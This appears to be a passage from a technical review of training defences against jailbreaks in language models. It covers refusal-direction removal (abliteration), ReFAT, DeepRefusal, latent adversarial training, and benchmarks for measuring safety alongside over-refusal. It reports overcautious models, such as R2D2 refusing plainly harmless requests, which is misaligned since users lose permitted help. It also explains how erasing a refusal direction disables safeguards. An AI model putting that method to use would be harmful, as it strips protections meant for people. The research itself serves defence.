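The first three figures for computation come from Sheshadri and colleagues, who counted the forward and backward passes in training Llama-2-7B-chat. By the same count, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training. Adding hidden-layer shifts to embedding shifts required no extra passes, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers. Apart from the R2D2 runs, every run fitted on a single data-centre GPU and finished within 12 hours.

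Training against a targeted adversary can reuse the triples from refusal training with an away loss, which already include the harmful answers the adversary aims for. Untargeted LAT needs only requests and refusals. All the methods in the table also use harmless data to keep the model useful, although CAPO and the personality variant of Merzouk and colleagues do not.

Access to the model's internals is the firmer constraint. Refusal training needs only text as input, so a company can let outsiders do it through an online service without revealing those internals. Latent adversarial training has to read and alter the hidden states while gradients flow back through them. Merzouk and colleagues note that outsiders therefore can't use it on models they can reach only through such a service, and they ran all their experiments on open models of seven or eight billion parameters. A company can apply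 the method to its own models, but outside researchers can't check how it would work on the largest ones.

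## Can the worst-case shift be read off the model's own refusal direction?

In the toy model, the most damaging shift pointed directly opposite to w, so knowing w was enough to find it without a search. The refusal direction is a close but inexact counterpart to w in a real model. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that erasing one direction from a chat model's residual stream stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the same direction made it refuse harmless ones. If the worst-case shift amounts to removing this direction, training can skip the 8 to 16 gradient steps that latent adversarial training uses for each search.

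### The direction and how to remove it

Finding the direction takes only two sets of requests and no training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used a set H of 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and a set B of 500 ordinary ones from the Alpaca dataset. For each instruction x they recorded the residual stream h^(l)(x) at layer l, at the last token of the user's turn, where the model is about to start its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

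$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h^{(l)}(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r^{(l)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|_2}$$

The number r̂·h measures how far an activation extends along this direction. To remove the direction, Yu and colleagues replace that number with its average over harmless requests:

$$h^{(l)}(x) \leftarrow h^{(l)}(x) - \bigl(\hat r\cdot h^{(l)}(x)\bigr)\hat r + \bar a\,\hat r, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x'\in B}\hat r\cdot h^{(l)}(x')$$

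If a harmful request's activation has a component of 7 along r̂ and harmless requests average 2, the edit changes the 7 to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues used a simpler version that sets the component to zero. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, the component is not near zero for harmless requests. Yu and colleagues saw the model's performance drop when they set it to zero, possibly because this produced activations unlike any the model normally has.

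This edit is often called abliteration when it is used as an attack. It requires access to the model's weights but very little computation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that abliteration lowers the refusal rate of Llama-2-7B-chat from 100% to about 20%.

### What jailbreaks do to the direction

An attacker who types a prompt can't edit activations, so the direction is useful for training only if ordinary jailbreaks also move activations along it. Yu and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For 400 harmful requests, they tried GCG, PAIR (in which another model keeps rewriting the request), AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a fixed set of human-written templates. They then averaged the change in activations from the plain request to the jailbreak for the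 attacks that worked. In all but the earliest layers, this average change pointed against the refusal direction, and it lay much closer to the same line than to a direction computed from a random split of the same prompts.

They then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the component along r̂ at its average value for the unaltered requests. All four attacks became largely ineffective. Holding the component at that level barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tests. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten. A model that refused everything would have done far worse on MT-Bench, which suggests that the attacks didn't fail merely because the push towards refusal was strong enough to override any jailbreak, whatever it had done to the activations.

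The evidence that removing the direction approximates the *worst* shift is weaker. For each request that a model refused, Yu and colleagues injected the refusal direction and 99 random vectors, all of length 1, one at a time, and ranked them by how far they moved the model from the refusal towards a harmful answer. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak baseline, as in the toy model, and even a mediocre direction should beat most of them. The comparison did not include shifts found by gradient search, which latent adversarial training uses, so it shows that the refusal direction is a good shift for an attacker but not how much better a search would do.

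### ReFAT

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method that Yu and colleagues built on these findings, replaces the search with the direction itself:

1. Every four training steps, the program draws 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and computes a refusal direction for each layer. It does this repeatedly because the direction moves as the weights change.
2. For each batch, the program decides at random, with probability p = 0.5, whether to attack. If so, it removes the direction from the activations of the harmful requests, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. It leaves out the harmless average, which cost time and made little difference.
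3. The weights move so that the refusal becomes more likely, with or without the direction.
4. The program also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, and never alters their activations.

With c for the refusal, y for a helpful answer and R for the directions at all the attacked layers, the loss is

$$-p\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_\theta(c\mid x, -R)\bigr] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_\theta(c\mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{harmless}})\bigr]$$

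where "−R" means that the program has removed the directions. Unlike the objective of Sheshadri and colleagues, this one has no inner maximum and no away loss, so it needs no harmful answers. Every request in a batch gets the same directions removed, whereas latent adversarial training searches for a separate shift for each request. At the end of training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

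Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones that sound risky. In the table of their results, the attack columns show success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges, and the last column gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and training | No attack | Human templates | AutoDAN | PAIR | GCG | Direction removed | MMLU | MT-Bench | Passes |
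|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 10.4 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 7.24 | – |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 6.85 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 64.4 | 6.66 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 36.5 | 65.0 | 6.94 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 6.54 | 11 / 11 |
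| ReFAT | 7.6 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 6.98 | 1.5 / 1 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 41.1 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 63.5 | 85.6 | 58.9 | 7.02 | – |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 15.3 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 6.70 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 39.5 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 57.2 | 6.97 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 9.7 | 10.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 19.9 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 6.85 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 5.8 | 6.5 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 58.2 | 6.94 | 1.5 / 1 |
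| **Gemma-7B** | 28.7 | 26.2 | 13.0 | 38.4 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 52.0 | 6.60 | – |
| Refusal training | 5.1 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 6.46 | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 4.4 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 6.50 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 5.2 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 18.8 | 52.4 | 6.53 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT did by far the best when the attacker removed the refusal direction, as expected, since it trains on exactly that attack. Against prompt-based attacks on Llama-3-8B, LAT better resisted GCG and AutoDAN, while ReFAT better resisted PAIR and the human templates. On Mistral-7B, ReFAT beat CAT against every attack tested. Models trained with ReFAT also scored within 0.7 points of the original models on MMLU.

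The comparison somewhat favours ReFAT, because Yu and colleagues tried several removal probabilities and sets of layers for their own method but kept the default settings for CAT and R2D2. Their LAT model was the one released by Sheshadri and colleagues, which was trained on different data. ReFAT's saving in computation is clearer, since it needs 2.5 passes, compared with 22 for LAT and CAT and 2,572 for R2D2. The paper's larger figure, 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, matches a count of forward passes alone.

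Some GCG strings still broke the ReFAT version of Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues point out that such contexts are very different from the plain English instructions in Alpaca, and suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied requests.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove the direction at random places instead of throughout a block of layers. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes candidate directions at every layer and at several token positions in the original model. It keeps the one that works best at causing refusals when added and preventing them when removed. During training, the activation at layer l and token t becomes

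$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\bigl(\hat r\cdot h_t^{(l)}\bigr)\,\hat r$$

where Q_l and M_{l,t} are independent random draws that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, the direction therefore disappears from any given layer and token about a quarter of the time. The draws cover the tokens of the answer as well as the request, and the program makes separate draws for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. DeepRefusal also trains on replies in which the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer are already in place and the model must still refuse. So it trains directly against prefilled answers, which ReFAT does not.

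On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xie and colleagues cut the success rate of direction removal from 92.5% to 0.2%. The protection depended heavily on p. In a separate set of runs, removal succeeded 79.7% of the time at p = 0.1, 73.5% at p = 0.3, 3.3% at p = 0.5, and never at p = 0.7 or p = 1. But the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 28.5% at p = 0.5 to 40.5% at p = 0.7 and 49.5% at p = 1, so Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best balance.

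The two methods differ in whether they recompute the direction during training. Xie and colleagues tried updating it, as ReFAT does, and removal then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that the updated directions were unstable and often failed the tests used to choose the original one. Yet Yu and colleagues updated theirs every four steps, from only 64 requests, and removal succeeded 10.4% of the time on the same model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, later measured an average of 4.4% for a released ReFAT model, also based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Recomputing the direction can evidently work, so Xie and colleagues' failure probably came from some detail of how they combined it with random removal.

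### What latent adversarial training does to the direction

Latent adversarial training never computes the refusal direction, but may change it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected a model trained against shifts in every direction to stop relying on any single one, but found something close to the opposite.

They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against shifted embeddings, and one trained against untargeted shifts at layer 4, using the code of Casper and colleagues. They computed the difference in activations for each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. In the model trained against layer-4 shifts, the top two directions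 accounted for about 74% of the variance (54% and 20%), compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model.

Next, they removed a refusal direction computed at layer 14 and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. The direction came from the model itself, the original model or the LAT model.

| Model | Its own direction removed | The original model's direction removed | The LAT model's direction removed |
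|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues stress that the LAT model did worst when they removed its own direction, but the difference could easily be chance. It trailed the original model by only 3.5 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.8 points on the two figures. The embedding-trained model is also weaker than it first appears. It refused 38.1% of requests with its own direction removed, but only 13.7% with the LAT model's direction removed. Its own direction was a poor guide to what controls its refusals, and an attacker can choose to remove a more effective one.

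When all the models are attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refuses most often, though with the original model's direction it beats the embedding-trained model by less than two points. LAT therefore seems to have made this model slightly harder to break and to have given attackers a more effective direction. The original model refused half as often when attacked with the LAT model's direction as with its own, so releasing a LAT-trained model could make related models without LAT training easier to attack.

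Abbas and colleagues call the LAT model's encoding of refusal more concentrated in their paper, but they called it more distributed in an earlier forum post about the same experiments. Both descriptions fit the results. The encoding is more distributed in that the second component's share of the variance grew from 5% to 20%, and more concentrated in that the top two components' combined share grew from 54% to 74%. The first component matters most to an attacker who removes one direction, and its share also grew. However, these shares measure how activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and some of that difference may not affect refusal. The study, a workshop poster, also covers only one model and the untargeted form of LAT.

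The evidence on targeted LAT conflicts. Three groups removed the refusal direction from a LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues found that this succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original model, and Xie and colleagues got 91.0%, compared with 92.5%. But Muhamed and colleagues got 6.8%, compared with 85.1%. Their LAT model also answered only 20.8% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, while the one Yu and colleagues tested answered 98.0% of a sample from the same set. A model that refuses almost anything sensitive will probably keep refusing after an attack, so the 6.8% is weak evidence that LAT protects the direction itself. The LAT models that Muhamed and colleagues trained from other base models support this explanation. The one based on GLM-4-9B stayed the most willing to answer harmless requests, and removing its refusal direction succeeded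 most often, at 59.2%.

LAT may leave this gap because its training shifts the model's representations of only the request's tokens, at a few layers and within a fixed budget. An attacker can remove the refusal direction at every layer and every token, including those of the answer.

### Is there only one direction?

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both assume that the refusal direction captures most of what an attacker would change. Several studies have questioned this, including two from 2025 that are summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and the harmfulness direction can survive a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction. This suggests that ReFAT might work by teaching the model to refuse based on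 the harmfulness signal that remains when the refusal direction is missing, though nobody has shown this.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals to help with crime, to write hate speech, to answer incomplete questions and to do things a model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the other's length. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal therefore did little to the rest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it made the model comply with 14% to 39% of the requests it had refused, depending on the kind.

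Yet Joad and colleagues also found that the eleven directions had similar effects. Adding any of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the models phrased the refusal. A single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds unlocked 69.5% of refused requests on Llama, 81.1% on Gemma and 87.1% on an early Qwen model. So one direction can unlock most refused requests if it is computed from requests that are varied enough, which fits the trouble that ReFAT had with Italian and slang.

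Wang and Miehling (2026) make a similar distinction in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They report that a single direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions do this about equally well. For refusals in general, even five directions together were not enough. Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction can switch off refusal therefore still holds for safety refusals, but that direction is not unique.

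A model trained to refuse without one direction may learn to rely on another. This lowers the loss just as well, but an attacker can then compute the new direction from the finished model. Something like this seems to have happened when Xie and colleagues applied DeepRefusal to Llama-2-7B. Removing the original model's direction from the trained model never worked, but removing one computed from the trained model worked 36.9% of the time. The same training held up much better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xie and colleagues attacked that model with directions built by Wollschläger's method to be perpendicular to or independent of one another. These attacks had succeeded 90.6% and 46.8% of the time on the original model, and never succeeded on the trained one. Training against a single direction can thus protect against others, but it did not do so reliably across models.

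An attacker who removes several directions in turn can still succeed. Muhamed and colleagues removed a direction, computed a new one with the first still missing, removed that too, and repeated this up to eight times. The attack's success rate against the ReFAT model peaked at 60%. The model's MT-Bench score had fallen to 4.01 by the eighth round, so some of the attack's remaining failures may reflect damaged text rather than refusal. The success rate reached 58% against RepBend, which reshapes the representations in training and was the most robust defence they tested with this attack.

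Their own defence, Decoy Direction Optimization, edits a few neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large, irrelevant signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. This misleads an attacker who looks for the refusal direction by comparing averages. An optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence lowered the success rate of removing the direction once from 85.1% to 1.8%, but repeated removal still reached 65%.

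## How is the trade-off between accuracy and safety measured?

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, even under attack, but nobody would use it. To judge a defence, researchers therefore need to measure how often attacks succeed, how well the model does on ordinary tasks, and how often it refuses harmless requests. Without the last measure, a defence that makes the model far less helpful can appear to have almost no downside.

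### What the tests contain

| Test | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful text requests, on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons | Attack success rate |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, plus 100 harmless ones on the same themes | Attack success rate |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions with four options, in 57 subjects | Percent correct (guessing gives 25%) |
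| ARC | Multiple-choice school science questions, in an easy set and a challenge set | Percent correct |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words that take several steps | Percent of final answers correct |
| MT-Bench | 80 tasks, each with a follow-up question | Average grade out of 10 from a language model |
| AlpacaEval | 805 everyday instructions | Percent of answers that a language model prefers to a reference model's |
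| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe lookalikes | Percent of harmless prompts refused |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and a smaller toxic set | Percent of harmless prompts refused |

To measure attack success, researchers run an attack on each harmful request and pass the model's replies to a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether they are harmful. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench's judge from Llama-2-13B. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues released in 2024, instead grades how much a reply would help someone who wanted to do harm. The judge notes whether the model refused and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is then

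$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\cdot\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}$$

A reply that complies and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. A reply that agrees to help but says nothing useful scores close to zero. A small model fine-tuned to predict these scores often replaces the full procedure.

XSTest checks whether a model can distinguish a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) from one about killing a person. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the test as saturated, so it no longer separates ordinary chat models well. It can still expose a model that adversarial training has made overcautious. OR-Bench is harder, especially its Hard-1K subset of about a thousand harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse. The version in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* detects refusals by looking for typical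 phrases, so a garbled or evasive reply counts as an answer.

### Why a model can refuse a great deal and still do well on MMLU

The usual set-up for MMLU checks which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's next token after the question, so the model doesn't write a reply. ARC also compares the probabilities of fixed answers. Since refusing isn't among the options, a model that would have declined to answer in conversation can still get the mark. The subject matter also makes refusal less likely, because questions about algebra or contract law rarely resemble requests for help with a crime. GSM8K, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval require written answers, so a refusal lowers the score, but they contain few sensitive requests.

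Xhonneux and colleagues also found that researchers used a chat template when they tested safety but left it out when they tested usefulness with MMLU and ARC. A chat template is a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Real chat assistants receive every message inside one, so the usefulness tests didn't match how the models would be used. A model could refuse most requests in chat and still have excellent scores for both safety and usefulness.

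The released R2D2 model came close to this. Without the template, it scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3 of Zephyr-7B, a comparable model with no adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues then gave it 40 plainly harmless requests with the template, such as explaining photosynthesis or the rules of soccer. It answered only 42.5%, while Zephyr answered all of them.

Using the template for MMLU would have revealed only a little of this. When Xhonneux and colleagues did so, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, or 5.4%. Assuming it would have answered those questions as accurately as the rest, the refusals lowered its score by about three points. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 questions, and the original Zephyr refused none.

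R2D2 refused so many of the 40 requests because of how they were worded. HarmBench mostly uses commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and Xhonneux and colleagues wrote their harmless requests in the same style. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also agreed to explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. It had evidently learned to refuse a type of phrasing as well as a type of subject. R2D2 did show some damage on MT-Bench, which does use the template, scoring 5.74 compared with Zephyr's 7.28. But a conversation test whose questions are worded differently from the harmful training data can easily miss refusals triggered by wording.

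### Tracing a Pareto frontier

A single training run gives one point on the trade-off, and its position depends on settings that the researcher chose. Changing these settings produces a whole series of models. If U stands for usefulness and A for attack success, model 1 dominates model 2 when

$$U_1 \ge U_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_1 \le A_2,$$

with at least one of the inequalities strict. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates.

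Researchers mostly move along the trade-off in one of three ways. They can change the weight λ on the retain loss in the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original. Researchers can also change how many gradient steps the adversary takes. More steps produce more damaging shifts for the model to withstand. This setting matters most in the version of CAT that Hu and colleagues use, which has no limit on the size of the shift. Researchers can vary the trade-off with the least compute by saving the model at intervals during one run, since robustness usually rises and usefulness falls as training continues.

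Xhonneux and colleagues traced the trade-off for a small Gemma model by training seven versions with CAPO. They varied the perturbation budget and β, a setting that controls how strongly training separates refusals from harmful answers. The results ranged from a very robust model with no measurable usefulness to one that was slightly more useful than the original but less robust. Depending on these settings, a model trained with CAPO can fall almost anywhere on the trade-off.

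Attacks such as GCG are slow, so researchers seldom run them in full on every saved model. Xhonneux and colleagues plotted GCG's loss instead of its success rate. This loss measures how improbable the harmful answer remains under attack. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between this loss and the loss of an attack on the embeddings, which takes much less compute. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence that the embedding attack can generally substitute for GCG.

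### Choosing which checkpoints to compare

Most papers compare one checkpoint, or saved model, per method, and which method looks better can depend on how that checkpoint is chosen. For example, a hypothetical method called Fast might change the model a lot with each update, while another called Slow changes it gradually.

| Updates | Fast: attack success | Fast: harmless requests answered | Slow: attack success | Slow: harmless requests answered |
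|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 90% | 30% | 97% |
| 200 | 8% | 80% | 18% | 94% |
| 400 | 3% | 60% | 8% | 90% |

If a researcher compares the two methods after 200 updates each, Fast is safer, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time against 18% for Slow. If the researcher instead compares them at equal usefulness, Slow is safer. Both answer 90% of harmless requests when Fast has had 100 updates and Slow has had 400, and attacks then succeed 20% of the time on Fast and 8% on Slow. Slow is also more useful at equal safety, answering 90% of harmless requests when attacks succeed 8% of the time, while Fast answers 80%. All three Slow checkpoints are on the Pareto frontier, but the only Fast checkpoint on it refuses 40% of harmless requests.

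Hu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of weight updates with the same optimiser settings. They tuned the settings on CAT, the baseline, and reused them for their own method, which should favour the baseline if anything. Equal training is easy to check and leaves little room for choosing a checkpoint that makes a method look good. But the comparison then partly measures how far each method moves the model per update, and a baseline that looks weak may only need more training. Equal training also doesn't equalise computation, since some methods need far more passes through the model for each update.

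Merzouk and colleagues compared methods at roughly equal usefulness. They report results at the most robust point where scores on standard tests are statistically indistinguishable from the original model's, which for their personality-based method meant stopping after 30 steps. That method reached low attack success in far fewer steps than targeted LAT, so a comparison at equal training would have largely reflected its speed. A weakness of this rule is that it depends on how precisely the tests measure usefulness. Noisy tests make a loss of usefulness harder to detect, which allows training to continue for longer, and tests that miss refusals may never detect the loss. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their standard tests can't distinguish a safer model from one that is just more reluctant to answer, so they also compared refusals on OR-Bench Hard-1K between models with similar attack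 success.

Comparing models at equal safety in this way is the most direct way to measure how much accuracy is lost for a given level of protection. It works poorly when both attack success rates are near zero, because the attacks are then too weak to show which model is safer. Small samples also make the comparison imprecise, so two models that seem equally safe may differ quite a lot. Xhonneux and colleagues ran their attacks on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request moved the result by 2.5 percentage points. If 2 of 40 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%. Hu and colleagues used 100 requests, and if 10 of 100 attacks succeed, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%.

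### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

An attacker who fails with one method can try another, so best-of-all attack success counts a request as broken if at least one attack in a set obtains a harmful answer. Suppose three attacks each break 10 of 100 requests. Their average success rate is 10%, but the best-of-all rate is 30% if they all break different requests and 10% if they all break the same ones.

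In general, for attacks with success rates a_1, …, a_K, the best-of-all rate A satisfies

$$\max_k a_k \;\le\; A \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\Bigr).$$

A table that lists each attack's success rate separately doesn't show how exposed a model is to someone who tries them all. The best-of-all rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any attack works on it, can only rise or stay the same when a researcher adds an attack. Two papers' rates are therefore comparable only if they used the same attacks with the same number of attempts.

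### Testing a defence on the data that trained it

Several defences are both trained and tested on requests from HarmBench. Xhonneux and colleagues trained on its training set and tested on its test set, so no request appeared in both. But the two sets cover the same kinds of harm and, as R2D2 showed, use the same phrasing. A model can therefore do well on the test by learning to refuse requests written in the benchmark's style, and still comply with harmful requests that are worded differently.

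Merzouk and colleagues make the same criticism of the LAT baseline they compare against, which was trained on HarmBench. Their own method was trained without harmful requests, so its low attack success is better evidence of generalisation than the baseline's. Hu and colleagues used a cleaner design, training on HarmBench and testing on JailbreakBench. The separation isn't complete, though, because JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from older collections.

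### Unreliable judges

All these attack success rates depend on a judge recognising a harmful answer. Earlier checks found that judges agreed closely with people, but mostly didn't cover the odd text that attacks can produce. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on the output of attacks. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled many replies to the unaltered requests, and also used GCG, a version of GCG that optimises its strings for a judge's approval, PAIR, and best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in a request and draws up to 10,000 replies.

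The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge flagged replies that it scored above 0.5. People then graded 6,642 of them from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Schwinn and colleagues counted grades of 3 and above as harmful. A reply that attempted to comply could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers rechecked 90 of the labelling tasks they had given to outside workers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

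By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%, though the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped. Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. HarmBench's judge was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests, and its accuracy on Gemma-27B's reached 58%. They also measured how well another judge, JailJudge, ranked Llama's harmful replies above its harmless ones. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its threshold wouldn't have helped much.

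The comparison with a coin flip is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the set contained only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. It excluded plain refusals, which any judge handles easily and which make up most of a model's output under attack. Because the set was balanced, a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score exactly 50%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about accuracy across all replies. It does show that flagged replies are often harmless, which is still a serious problem because attack success rates count flagged replies.

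The error grows with the number of replies an attack samples, since one false alarm is enough to mark a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless replies is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Best-of-all scoring accumulates false alarms in the same way. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for them by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

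This correction can be too large when a request has several flagged replies. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is about 91%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. However, a judge may make the same mistake about similar replies, so ten flags are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, because people reviewed only the flagged ones.

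Using more judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This is a reason for caution about results averaged over several judges, including those in Yu and colleagues' comparison of ReFAT with LAT and CAT. Choosing requests that are easier to judge helped more. On the 41 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%, from a figure that Schwinn and colleagues give as 57% in their text and 53% in a caption. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so 70% is probably optimistic.

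Judges' errors can distort comparisons between defences, because their accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and a defence can change how a model writes. Schwinn and colleagues tested no adversarially trained models, so their study doesn't show whether judges overstate or understate the success of attacks on them. They suggest that the garbled replies from circuit breakers may be even harder to judge.

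### Scoring released models

Evaluations of commercial models now measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart, and experts wrote between four and seven questions for judging the replies to each harmful prompt. This gives the judge more specific instructions than a general question about harm would. The 2025 results in Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* show a clear trade-off between models that are now old:

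| Model | Average risk, out of 100 | Over-refusal, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Each step down the table brings more risk and less over-refusal, so none of the four dominates another.

More recent attack results don't always come with a measure of unnecessary refusals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, but this rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses a chemistry student's innocent questions. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

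The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which launched on 1 December 2026, combines both kinds of refusal in one score. It has five components, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, come from public evaluations. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Its harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't make up for refusing them by answering unrelated questions, such as algebra problems.

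The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals. The choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more open model refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the open model scores higher, at 92.5 to 84.5. If refusals count three times as much, the cautious model scores higher, at 91.75 to 91.25, even though it refuses six times as many harmless requests. The two separate rates are therefore more informative than the combined score.

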